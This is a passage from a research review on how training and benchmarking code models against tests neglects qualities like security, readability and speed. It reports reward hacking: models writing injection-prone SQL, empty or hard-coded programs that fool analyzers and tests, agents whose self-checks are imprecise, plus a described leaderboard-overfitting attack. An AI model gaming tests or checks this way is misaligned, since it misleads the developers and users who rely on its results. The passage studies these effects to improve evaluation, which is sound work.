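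Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI found a similar effect in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* when they rewarded models only for correctness. They trained the models to solve grade-school mathematics problems and asked people to check the solutions in limited time. The checkers made nearly twice as many mistakes on the heavily optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. The researchers then trained models to write solutions that a smaller model could check, and people also found these easier to check. This method produced about half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone.

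The best-known case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, came a few months later. It learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and a fixed output format. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model without this reward, its reasoning gradually mixed languages more. Adding the reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. Comparing training with and without the reward is the right kind of test, but this one concerns a model's written reasoning and a fault that a simple word count can detect.

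Later work traced part of the problem to the training formula. GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek's models, originally averaged the penalty for a wrong answer over the answer's length. Each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer therefore received a tenth of the penalty given to each token of a 100-token one, so the model was more likely to keep producing long wrong answers. Kadam cites this result and another in which reward gains in training on human preferences came largely from longer responses. He found no study that measured whether either effect makes programs longer. If either does, developers could remove some of the excess length by correcting the formula, without adding a reward for brevity.

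Machine-written proofs provide weaker evidence about causes. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to shorten Lean proofs, with Lean checking that they remained valid. The model shortened proofs from leading provers trained with reinforcement learning by 87% on the miniF2F benchmark and by 57% on the harder PutnamBench. The original proofs were therefore much longer than necessary. But the paper did not compare the provers' proofs before and after reinforcement learning, so the excess length might have predated it. Training a prover on the shortened proofs also improved its performance, which suggests that brevity and success at proving need not conflict.

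### Code trained with and without a quality reward

Few code studies measure what happens to qualities outside the reward. Of the 124 training studies in Kadam's review, 15 measured a quality that the training did not target. Kadam's own reinforcement learning experiment rewarded passing tests and a clean analyzer report together, and did not train a separate model on tests alone. No code study from 2025 or 2026 seems to meet all the conditions of the deciding experiment, but a few come close.

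The closest is by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with a reward for the fraction of tests passed, a reward for code in which an automatic detector found no defects, or both. Two of their task sets concern security. One of these, SafeSQL, asks for programs that look things up in a database, and the main danger is SQL injection. Here are two ways to find rooms below a price that a user types in:

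```python
cur.execute(f"SELECT name FROM rooms WHERE price < {limit}")
cur.execute("SELECT name FROM rooms WHERE price < ?", (limit,))
```

Both lines work when the user types an ordinary price. But if the user types `0 OR 1=1`, the first line runs that text as part of the command and lists every room. The second line treats whatever the user types as a value.

The third task set, APPS+, concerns maintainability. Its detector is MyPy, a tool that checks Python's type annotations, the notes that say what kind of value a function takes and returns. The table gives the share of passing programs in which the detector found no defect, calculated from the published results:

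| Task set | Model size | Untrained | Trained on tests | Trained on tests and detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ (security) | 0.5B | 29% | 12% | 68% |
| | 3B | 39% | 27% | 82% |
| | 7B | 37% | 37% | 81% |
| SafeSQL (security) | 0.5B | 49% | 3% | 91% |
| | 3B | 45% | 7% | 100% |
| | 7B | 91% | 4% | 100% |
| APPS+ (type annotations) | 0.5B | 25% | 30% | 95% |
| | 3B | 20% | 20% | 94% |
| | 7B | 18% | 18% | 93% |

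On APPS+, the two trained 7B models have the same pass rate, 66.7%, so they can be compared at equal correctness. Training on tests raised the pass rate from 59.0% but neglected code quality, leaving the share of clean programs unchanged. The model's type annotations were already poor before training, and it was able to write better ones, since it did so when they were rewarded. Prompting had a much smaller effect. Instructing the untrained 7B model to write maintainable code raised the share of all its programs that passed MyPy from 15.8% to only 23.1%.

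On SafeSQL, training on tests alone made the 7B model's code worse. Before training, the model wrote 55 working programs for the 85 test tasks, and the detector found nothing wrong with 50 of them. After training, it wrote 74 working programs, of which only 3 were clean. Solving harder tasks could lower the share of clean programs, but it cannot explain why their number also fell. On SecCodePLT+, harder tasks might explain some of the fall in the clean share for the smaller models, which solved several times as many tasks after training and wrote more clean programs in total.

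It is unclear why training on SafeSQL's tests favored queries open to injection. Pasting the user's text into the command may have been easier to get right, so that it passed the tests slightly more often. If the reward had favored neither way of writing a query, training would probably have strengthened the more common one, which in the 7B model was the safe one. An accident in one training run is also less likely, because all three models ended up with nearly the same result.

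Yao and colleagues graded the third group of models with the same detector that had rewarded them, so the scores of 91% to 100% on SafeSQL may exaggerate how secure that code is. This problem does not affect the models trained only on tests, because the detector played no part in their training. But the detector is deliberately cautious and raises some false alarms, and no one attacked the programs to see which alarms were real. Training that made the models adopt one harmless pattern the detector flags would produce much the same fall in their scores. On APPS+, the maintainability check covers only type annotations, which are a small part of maintainability, so a tangled function with correct annotations passes.

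*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) also uses SecCodePLT+ but has a better measure. It compares six reward settings that give the same reward for passing tests and differ only in how they compute the security reward. It grades the programs with the benchmark's own functional and safety tests, which no reward uses. Applying the same grading to a model trained only on tests would show whether the losses that Yao and colleagues found are real.

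### Speed and self-checking

Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, ran a similar comparison for speed. They trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 programming tasks, each with an ordinary solution and a faster one by an expert. One copy earned reward only for correct programs. Another earned more for a correct program the closer it came to the expert's speed, and a little partial credit for a failed program that at least compiled or ran. The results on 306 new tasks were:

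| Training | Correct programs | Correct but no faster than the ordinary solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 (26%) |
| Correctness only | 153 | 56 (37%) |
| Correctness, speed and partial credit | 167 | 25 (15%) |

The two trained copies solved similar numbers of tasks, but the one trained only for correctness wrote more than twice as many slow programs. As with type annotations, the model could do better than the correctness reward led it to do. The gap of ten percentage points between the first two rows is weak evidence that training for correctness made the programs slower, because it could easily be chance when one row has only 34 programs, and the untrained model probably solved the easier tasks.

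The speed reward also accounts for less of the improvement than it appears to in the table. When Jing and colleagues removed the partial credit for failed programs, the model solved 121 tasks and beat the ordinary solution on 95 of them. The copy trained only for correctness beat the ordinary solution on 97. Without the partial credit, rewarding speed reduced the number of slow programs but did not increase the number of fast ones.

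A second change in training can distort such comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), most of the apparent benefit of rewarding speed came from additional tests used in training. Models trained with both the speed reward and the additional tests did up to 21% better at a medium speed threshold than models with ordinary training. Compared with a model rewarded only for correctness but trained with the same additional tests, their largest gain was 5%, and it came with an 8% relative loss at the loosest threshold.

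*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) has the best-matched pair, though it measures how well agents check their work and not how clear their code is. It trained two copies of the same checkpoint on the same tasks, with the same number of updates and attempts. One was rewarded only for correct code, and the other was also rewarded for how well it checked its work. They solved 39.6% and 40.7% of tasks on the first attempt, respectively, but the precision of their checks was 28.5% and 38.4%. The correctness reward alone did not fix poor checking, which makes an agent less useful to a programmer who relies on its reports.

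Training on weak tests does not always make a model exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which researchers trained small models on either MBPP's original tests or stronger ones. The original tests accepted some wrong programs, so a model could have learned to write more of them. The amount of reward that went to wrong programs stayed flat throughout training, however, and both groups of models improved. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so larger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn to exploit weak tests.

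### Training for SWE-bench and other coding tasks

A related question is whether a model that improves on one benchmark gets worse at other coding work. Shibaev and colleagues, most of them at the software company JetBrains, tested this in August 2026 with seven public models whose developers had trained them for SWE-bench. The training had raised their SWE-bench Verified scores by 13 to 33 percentage points over the models they started from. Shibaev and colleagues built three new kinds of task from Django, the benchmark's largest source: writing a function from its description, completing a half-written function, and repairing a broken one. They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. These are the results for one of the seven, Skywork-SWE:

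| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Writing | Completing | Repairing | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (before) | 7.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 47.4% | 28.2% |
| Skywork-SWE (after) | 38.0% | 68.8% | 57.7% | 41.8% | 27.3% |

Across all seven models, scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons on these other tasks and rose in ten. Repair scores fell for six models, even though SWE-bench is supposed to test code repair. Writing scores rose for six models.

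This is good evidence that a large gain on SWE-bench need not carry over to similar work in the same project, but weaker evidence of harm. Each model had one attempt per task, so small differences may be noise. Two of the models sometimes failed because they did not follow the required output format, which is a defect but does not show that they programmed worse. Without those two, scores fell in 11 of 20 comparisons and rose in nine, about what chance would produce. The models also worked without the agent software in which they had learned to fix bugs. When Shibaev and colleagues added training on a single Django task, models improved at that task in all six cases, but scores on the other tasks fell in 13 of 18 comparisons. Several kinds of narrow training therefore seem to have this effect.

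The Django tasks measure only whether code passes tests, so they cannot show whether a model trained for SWE-bench writes code that is harder to read. The study also provides more evidence about imitation than about rewards for passing tests, because most of the seven models had learned from records of agents fixing bugs. The exception, DeepSWE-Preview, was trained with reinforcement learning and was the only model to improve on most of the other tasks.

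*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, November 2026) gives a more favorable picture of reinforcement learning. Mehta and Chen trained five versions of NVIDIA's open model, each on a different set of tasks, including software engineering, office work with company software, and questions about PDF documents. Each version improved on the benchmarks they had chosen for its subject. The software engineering version's score rose from 86.9% to 92.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 and from 63.9% to 70.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Other groups had built both benchmarks, and the training data excluded projects that appear in SWE-Bench Pro. The gains agree with those in their earlier study with Ritchie. Mehta and Chen's company, Surge AI, built the training tasks, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

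Even here, the gains were limited. The software version scored 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified, against 73.3% before training. On Terminal-Bench, it gained 6.3 points in a harness it had trained in but only 1.6 in another, and the interval for the smaller gain includes zero. The difference could mean that the model relies on the first harness, though the intervals for the two gains overlap.

The most useful result on neglected qualities comes from AutomationBench, which gives an agent 600 office tasks and checks by program whether it finished the work and whether it broke any of the task's rules. The document version, which had trained only on answering questions about PDFs, completed 8.0 percentage points more of the office tasks than before, so its skill did carry over. But the share of tasks in which it broke at least one rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. The office-work version had trained with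 a reward that fell to zero or below if the agent changed something it should have left alone. It completed 12.7 percentage points more tasks, and the share in which it broke a rule fell from 37.3% to 32.5%.

An agent that gets more done has more chances to break a rule, which could explain the first result. The second shows that an agent can get more done without breaking more rules. The two versions differed in their training tasks as well as their rewards, so the comparison cannot prove that the penalty caused the difference. It does fit the pattern in the code studies, where a quality improved when it was rewarded and otherwise stayed the same or declined.

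### Stronger models and cleaner code

The models with the highest test scores seem to write the best programs, which suggests that optimization for tests does not generally ruin code. In Kadam's comparison of thirteen current models, the more capable ones also wrote more maintainable and more secure code, and in SlopCodeBench's original test the best solver produced the least eroded programs. There are exceptions, such as a newer model that passed more tests but had more severe bugs in an analysis Kadam mentions by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools.

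This evidence counts against any simple claim that higher scores mean worse code. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training on tests, because other stages of training could offset a decline in quality from that stage. Tests may also reward clear code indirectly. Comparing finished models cannot distinguish these explanations, but published measurements of code quality from just before and just after a tests-only stage could.

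Weak ability is currently the least supported explanation, because the same small models wrote properly annotated programs, and the same larger model wrote fewer slow ones, once developers rewarded them for it. Habits from before the training explain the missing annotations better than optimisation does, since training on tests left those habits unchanged. The evidence that optimisation causes the decline is strongest for SafeSQL, where most of the 7B model's working programs were clean before training and almost none were afterwards. Summaries and mathematical solutions became less readable, so a similar decline in code is plausible, but nobody has yet had programmers read code from the same model before and after training on tests alone.

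## Putting quality into the score

In training experiments by Yao and colleagues and by Jing and colleagues, models wrote better-annotated or faster programs once the reward covered annotations or speed. Benchmark designers can try the same approach by measuring what the tests leave out and adding it to the score. Whether this works depends on how they combine the measures and whether a program can score well on the new measure without being better.

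### Three ways to combine measures

A weighted sum multiplies each measure by its importance and adds the results. A minimum threshold gives an output no credit unless it reaches a set level on every measure. A separate report lists the measures side by side and leaves readers to weigh them.

Suppose a benchmark scores versions of `unique` on the three tests and on cognitive complexity. The weighted sum is half the share of tests passed plus half the readability, defined as 1 − complexity/30. A program meets the minimums if it passes all three tests and has a complexity of at most 15. The last row shows a new program that always returns an empty list, which is the right answer to the third test.

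| Version of `unique` | Tests passed | Cognitive complexity | Weighted sum | Meets both minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Tangled | 3 of 3 | 24 | 0.60 | No |
| One-line | 3 of 3 | 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Hard-coded | 3 of 3 | 2 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Always empty | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.67 | No |

A separate report would show only the tests and complexity columns. All three methods put the clear version ahead of the tangled one, which the tests alone cannot do. But the weighted sum also puts the always-empty program ahead of the tangled one, because its perfect readability makes up for two failed tests. With these figures, that happens whenever the tests count for less than about 55% of the score.

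Minimums prevent this trade, but they make the exact cutoff very important. If the complexity limit is 15, a program with a complexity of 16 gets nothing, while programs with complexities of 15 and 3 do equally well, so there is no reward for improving code that is already within the limit.

Reporting quality separately requires no weights or cutoffs. It works best when one program is at least as good as the other on every measure, as the clear version is compared with the tangled one. If the report also lists running time, the choice between the clear and one-line versions depends on the reader, since the one-line version has lower complexity but is far slower on long lists. But leaderboards usually rank by a single number, and reinforcement learning requires a single reward, so somebody often has to combine the measures.

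None of the three methods can make up for a bad measure. The hard-coded version gets a higher weighted sum than the clear one and meets both minimums.

### How FrontierCode grades a patch

FrontierCode's score combines minimums with a weighted sum. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released the benchmark in June 2026, partly because METR had found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than twenty of the projects' maintainers built the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each.

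For each task, a maintainer writes a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers cover faults that would make the maintainer refuse the patch, such as wrong behavior, poor performance or changes to unrelated files. Non-blockers include style, type safety and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

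A rubric for `unique` might give 60% of the weight to the tests, 20% to speed on long lists and 20% to avoiding duplicated code, with only the tests as a blocker. The clear version would score 100% and the tangled one 60%. If the maintainer also made speed a blocker, the tangled version would score zero, so the score depends heavily on what each maintainer considers unacceptable.

Ordinary tests check what the patch does, and the project's own build and style commands check that it compiles and follows the formatting rules. FrontierCode also runs the agent's tests against the old code, and they must fail there. Suppose the old `unique` removed a repeat only when it directly followed the same number. A test with [3, 1, 3, 2, 1] would fail on that code and meet the criterion, but a test with [−4, −4, 7] would pass, so it could not show that the agent had fixed anything. However, a test that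 calls a newly added function meets the criterion whatever it checks, because the old code doesn't have that function.

Scope limits specify which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model can also check that the changes stay within a particular function. For tasks with many valid solutions, another model adapts the hidden tests, before they run, to the names and error messages the agent chose. This would help with over-strict tests like the `get_annotation` one in SWE-bench Verified, but a mistake in adapting the tests could let a wrong program pass.

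Criteria that tests cannot check, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions, go to a language model that reads the patch. One task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, asks for a function `LOG_WARNING()` that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and for its use wherever the program prints a warning. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something like this:

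```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Some tools may then reject the file.\n";
```

Both lines currently go to the error stream, but if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line will go to the file. One of the blockers requires the whole message to go through `LOG_WARNING()`, so the patch scores zero. No test of the program's current output could have caught this, since the output is identical either way. The zero is still harsh, because a real reviewer could point out the problem and the agent could fix it in a minute.

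Maintainers also try to break their own rubrics. They first play a lazy or hostile programmer trying to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution. Then they write a valid solution that differs from the reference, to check whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. Devin looks for further ways to cheat. Each maintainer must also write four solutions meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%, to test whether the rubric gives better patches higher scores.

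Lu and colleagues report a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. The figure comes from their own analysis of agents' attempts, and they keep the tasks private, so outsiders can't easily check it. A rubric revised to stop Devin from gaming it may also still let other agents do so.

### FrontierCode scores

At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.8, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version and compared eight models on it and on version 1.1:

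| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

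Models' scores differ much more on the new version, but the reason is unclear. Its tasks have 43% more blockers, and the reference solutions also change 89% more lines of code on average, so models may be failing on quality or because the tasks are larger. Each model's score is also from its best reasoning setting, which slightly favors models that Cognition tested at many settings.

The added blockers put more weight on thoroughness. If a prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. A criterion like that could have caught the narrow `xrange` fix in SWE-Maintain that passed its tests but broke a later change. Requiring such fixes can conflict with the limits on scope, so maintainers have to decide for each task when extra work stops being thorough and becomes unnecessary. Even the projects' own developers often fell short of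 this standard. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition uses a reference solution that differs from the project's original change, often because its reviewers found overlooked cases.

Kadam ran thirteen models through FrontierCode's official grader. The quality penalty, which is how far the weighted score falls below the plain pass rate, was only 1 to 8 points for the frontier models. On SusVibes, by comparison, the same models' pass rates were 38 to 44 points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. FrontierCode's penalty reflects only the non-blocking criteria, because a patch that fails a design blocker, as the `LOG_WARNING()` patch did, counts as a failure in both figures. A small penalty therefore doesn't mean that nearly all the working patches were well written.

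Cognition has a commercial interest in what the benchmark rewards through Devin and SWE-2, which appears to be its own model. The results do not obviously favor the company, since SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models. The research group Epoch AI also lists results in *FrontierCode 1.1*, but it takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so they are not an independent check. Epoch AI also describes another defense in version 1.1, which gives zero to any run flagged for looking up the solution online.

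### Tuning code to an analyzer

Rubrics like FrontierCode's are expensive, so many researchers who try to improve code quality rely on automatic analyzers. Only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any quality beyond the one they were trying to improve. In nearly three out of ten cases where a technique improved its target, researchers did not report its effect on correctness. These proportions are approximate, because a language model extracted the results and a second reader disagreed with about a fifth of its judgments on whether a measure had risen or fallen.

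The review describes several ways to satisfy an analyzer without improving the code. Some fixes cleared the warnings from the scanner CodeQL but did not satisfy human reviewers. Deleted code received perfect maintainability scores, and some programs looked faster in timing tests because they stored earlier results. When one study required each revision of a program to pass a static analyzer, the rate of hidden security losses rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. The analyzer's rules did not detect when a revision removed defensive code.

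Yao and colleagues found that rewarding quality alone taught a model to write empty programs or only comments, since an empty file has no vulnerabilities or type errors to detect. The always-empty version of `unique` scores well on complexity for the same reason. Kadam reports that the reinforcement learning methods that avoid this collapse also reward correctness. Rewarding correctness rules out the empty program but not the hard-coded one, which passes the tests and has almost nothing for an analyzer to flag.

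The same trade can occur even when models still write programs. In another study that Kadam cites, many techniques for secure code more than halved a model's joint performance, which counts only programs that both work and are secure. Researchers who measured security alone could have reported some of those techniques as successes.

### Revision and selection at equal cost

Kadam also compared ten techniques on four models, giving each technique the same number of model calls. In one technique, an analyzer loop, the model writes a program, receives up to three of the analyzers' findings, and revises the program. The loop keeps the revision only if the visible tests pass and the number of findings falls. The comparison method was best-of-four, which draws four separate programs and, from those that pass the visible tests, keeps the one with the lowest weighted count of findings.

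A second model, acting as a judge, rated the readability and maintainability of each program from 1 to 5. The table gives the number of maintainability issues per thousand lines, followed by the judge's average rating:

| Model | One attempt | Analyzer loop | Best-of-four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 issues, rated 4.30 | 7.8 issues, rated 4.53 | 15.3 issues, rated 4.73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 issues, rated 3.55 | 11.3 issues, rated 3.75 | 21.8 issues, rated 3.92 |
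| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 issues, rated 3.74 | 10.2 issues, rated 3.94 | 19.2 issues, rated 4.48 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 issues, rated 3.96 | 10.8 issues, rated 3.84 | 20.7 issues, rated 4.27 |

The loop removed more than 60% of the issues and best-of-four only 25% to 29%, but the judge preferred the best-of-four programs for every model. The loop did not generally make the code worse, since its programs got higher ratings than a single attempt on three of the four models. But it improved the analyzer's measure much more than the judge's ratings.

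This fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law. When a model writes programs without feedback from an analyzer, those with fewer warnings may also tend to be better organized, so selecting for fewer warnings also selects for better organization. But revising a program to remove a warning doesn't necessarily improve anything else.

Human readers only weakly supported the judge's preference. Across all models, two raters scored the loop's programs 0.14 points lower than the best-of-four programs on the same scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26. The loop also lowered HumanEval+ scores by 5 to 10 points on three models, even though its programs had to pass the visible tests. But on programming contests held after the models' training, no technique detectably changed correctness.

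Asking for quality did not help either. With a single call and no selection afterwards, telling the models to write good code added 4 to 7 maintainability issues per thousand lines on all four models. But on SlopCodeBench, a prompt that named particular bad habits made GPT-5.5's code much cleaner. Specific instructions may work better than general ones, although the two experiments also used different models, tasks and measures.

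In a larger test, Kadam ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B and compared each with a best-of-n system that used roughly as many calls. On the quality they were meant to improve, 51 did better than a single attempt, but only one beat best-of-n by more than the 95% interval, and 22 did worse than best-of-n. If no technique were truly better than best-of-n, chance would still make one or two of the 66 appear to beat it by that margin. Much of the improvement in the original studies may therefore have come from making more attempts.

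Best-of-n has two weaknesses as a standard of comparison. On both Gemma models, its programs failed more hidden tests as it drew more samples. Its ranking rule uses an analyzer, which gives it an advantage on measures that the same kind of analyzer computes. Kadam therefore also compared the ten techniques on complexity, attacks, security tests and judges' ratings, which the ranking rule does not use. Prompting, planning, self-criticism, a reviewing agent and retrieved examples still rarely beat best-of-n.

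### Language models as judges

A language model used as a judge can read names, comments and structure that a complexity formula ignores, and it costs far less than a human reviewer. But such judges tend to favor longer answers, answers in a certain position, and their own output. In one study that Kadam cites, every judge changed its scores after superficial edits to the code, such as renamed variables or added comments. In another, judges preferred longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones.

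The direction of the bias matters if developers train against the judge. A judge that gives longer programs higher scores could lead a model to pad its programs with comments, while an analyzer that counts issues could lead it to write as little as possible. Using both might cancel some of the error, but a program with a lot of harmless padding could still score well on both.

For his own experiments, Kadam used Claude Opus 5.5 as the main judge and controlled for length. He drew a sample of 440 programs before looking at any automatic scores, then rated them himself. His ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the judge's. A second person, who saw neither his ratings nor the automatic scores, rated 383 of the same programs, and the correlation between the two people's ratings was 0.66. So on these programs, the judge agreed with a human about as well as two humans agreed with each other.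 This is much better than the weak agreement on CoReEval, but the samples and judges differed, which is a good reason to check a judge against people on the programs it will grade.

Claude Opus 5.5 was both a judge and one of the models tested, and it rated its own programs the highest of the four. Those programs also had the fewest analyzer issues, so the ratings may have been fair. GPT-6.1 Sol, a judge from another company, ranked all thirteen models in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.79. Self-preference is less of a problem when a judge compares two techniques used by the same model, because that model wrote both programs.

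Judges may be more reliable when they compare two outputs than when they rate one. A judge might give both the clear and the tangled version of `unique` a 4 if it rates them separately, but it has to look for a difference if asked which is better. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether such comparisons can still distinguish models once nearly all of them solve a benchmark's tasks.

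The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and took the tasks that the three best models of one half-year had all solved. Judges compared records of how newer models solved those tasks with the older models' records. Every record ended in a correct answer, so pass rates could not distinguish the models. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how well the newer models would do on harder tasks.

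Across 16 models, pairwise comparison reduced the squared prediction error by a factor of 5.3 relative to a baseline that assumed each new model was as capable as the average older one. Rating one record at a time also had a lower error than the baseline, but the advantage was not statistically reliable. In coding, much of the information was in the models' reasoning. Hiding it raised the pairwise error from 0.18 to 0.62, while hiding the tool calls and their results made no difference. This limits the method's use on commercial models, whose makers often do not release the full reasoning.

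The predictions sometimes failed badly. Judges that used models from late 2024 for comparison underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and solved tasks in a new way. In mathematics and science, pairwise judging did no better than the baseline in four of ten tests on different periods. The method predicts whether a model can solve harder tasks, not whether people can maintain its code. Nobody had trained these models to score well with the judges, so the results don't show how well the method would work if someone did.

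### When another measure helps

A new measure is most useful when the existing score does not predict it. Across Kadam's thirteen models, the pass rate on recent contest problems correlated at −0.96 with maintainability issues per thousand lines and at 0.95 with the share of CWEval programs that both worked and were secure. Its correlation with efficiency, measured in processor instructions, was only 0.22. For ranking these models, an efficiency score would add much more than a maintainability score. But the thirteen range from fairly weak models to some of the strongest, so the correlations are of little use for comparing two models of similar ability. A security score can still be worth reporting for its absolute value, since even the strongest models wrote many programs that worked but were insecure.

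It also helps to use a measure that a method can't easily improve without improving the quality itself. Among the 66 techniques, those aimed at security reduced a detector's warnings far more often than they raised the share of working, secure programs. About half of the techniques aimed at efficiency shortened the measured running time without reducing the number of instructions. Security tests and instruction counts were therefore better checks than the warnings and timings that many of the original studies relied on.

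Developers who train or select on a new measure need a different one to judge the result. For instance, Yao and colleagues' near-perfect SafeSQL results came from the same detector that supplied the reward. The analyzer loop would have looked clearly best if Kadam had counted only analyzer issues. A small sample of human reviews kept out of training could serve as the separate measure, even if it is too small to rank many models.

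For `unique`, adding one more test would help more than adding a complexity score. The test could use a list of 100,000 different numbers and a time limit of one second. The clear version would pass, the tangled and one-line versions would be too slow, and the hard-coded one would return an empty list. The test would still accept a fast program with misleading names or duplicated code, so a reviewer or a well-checked judge would have to catch those.

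## Hidden, fresh and varied tests

Designers can make an evaluation harder to tune for by hiding the tests, replacing the tasks or changing their format, instead of adding the neglected quality to the score. How much this helps depends on how developers have been tuning their methods. They may use repeated scores to learn about one set of tasks, train on similar tasks, or test many versions and publish only the best.

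### Learning from repeated scores

Adaptive overfitting happens when people use earlier scores on a test set to decide what to try next, even if nobody sees the answers. Suppose a developer scores twenty checkpoints on a 500-task benchmark, and each would solve 70% of all possible tasks of that kind. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so if the errors are independent, the highest score will be 3.8 points too high on average. Real checkpoints tend to solve the same tasks, which makes the inflation smaller.

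A deliberate attack can inflate a score much more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes one against the leaderboard of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. In a task with thousands of yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and answers each question with the majority vote of the sheets kept. These sheets agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. With 1,000 random sheets and 4,000 questions, the final sheet would score about 61%, but it would do no better than chance on any other questions. The inflation grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions.

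Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals less. It reports a new score only if a submission beats the team's best reported score by more than a fixed step, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of 2 points, four submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Measured score | Ordinary leaderboard reports | Ladder reports |
|---|---|---|---|
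| First | 70.2% | 70.2% | 70% |
| Second | 71.4% | 71.4% | 70% |
| Third | 69.8% | 69.8% | 70% |
| Fourth | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72% |

On the ordinary leaderboard, the team learns that its second submission beat its third by 1.6 points. That difference may be noise, but the team can keep whatever it changed and build on it. The Ladder gives both submissions the same score, but it also hides small improvements that are real.

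Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows at most with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. If submissions rise from 100 to 10,000, the inflation from the attack on an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold, while the Ladder's bound grows by about a quarter. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, and the Ladder gives no estimate for a submission that does not improve on it.

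Because a good step size is hard to choose in advance, a second version of the Ladder calculates one for each submission. A gain counts only if it exceeds s/√n, where n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between the new submission and the best earlier one. Suppose a new agent gains 2 points on 500 tasks. If it solves 30 tasks that the old one failed and fails 20 that the old one solved, the threshold is 1.4 points and the gain counts. If it solves 105 that the old one failed and fails 95 that the old one solved, the gain is still 2 points but the threshold is 2.8, so the old score stays.

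When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest, this version produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method. The rule therefore seems to do little harm in an ordinary competition. The replay could not show how well the rule prevents overfitting, because the contestants had hardly overfitted.

The Ladder also needs a host who keeps the answers private and knows who is submitting. A participant with several accounts gets several sets of feedback, and according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The tasks and tests of SWE-bench Verified are public, so a company can run them on its own computers as often as it likes.

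### How much harm reuse has done

The best evidence on ordinary reuse comes from image recognition, where researchers tuned models to the same few test sets for about a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period as the original, and paid online workers to check what the pictures showed.

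Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The drop for any model has three possible parts:

drop = overfitting to the old test set + difference in difficulty + sampling error.

Sampling error was only about 1 point. To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. The newer models' gains were larger on the new pictures, when they should have shrunk if years of tuning had mostly fitted models to the old ones. AlexNet, an early neural network, scored 56.5% on the old ImageNet set and 44.0% on the new one, while the model with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The gap between them therefore widened from 26.4 to 28.2 points. The ranking of the models stayed almost the same.

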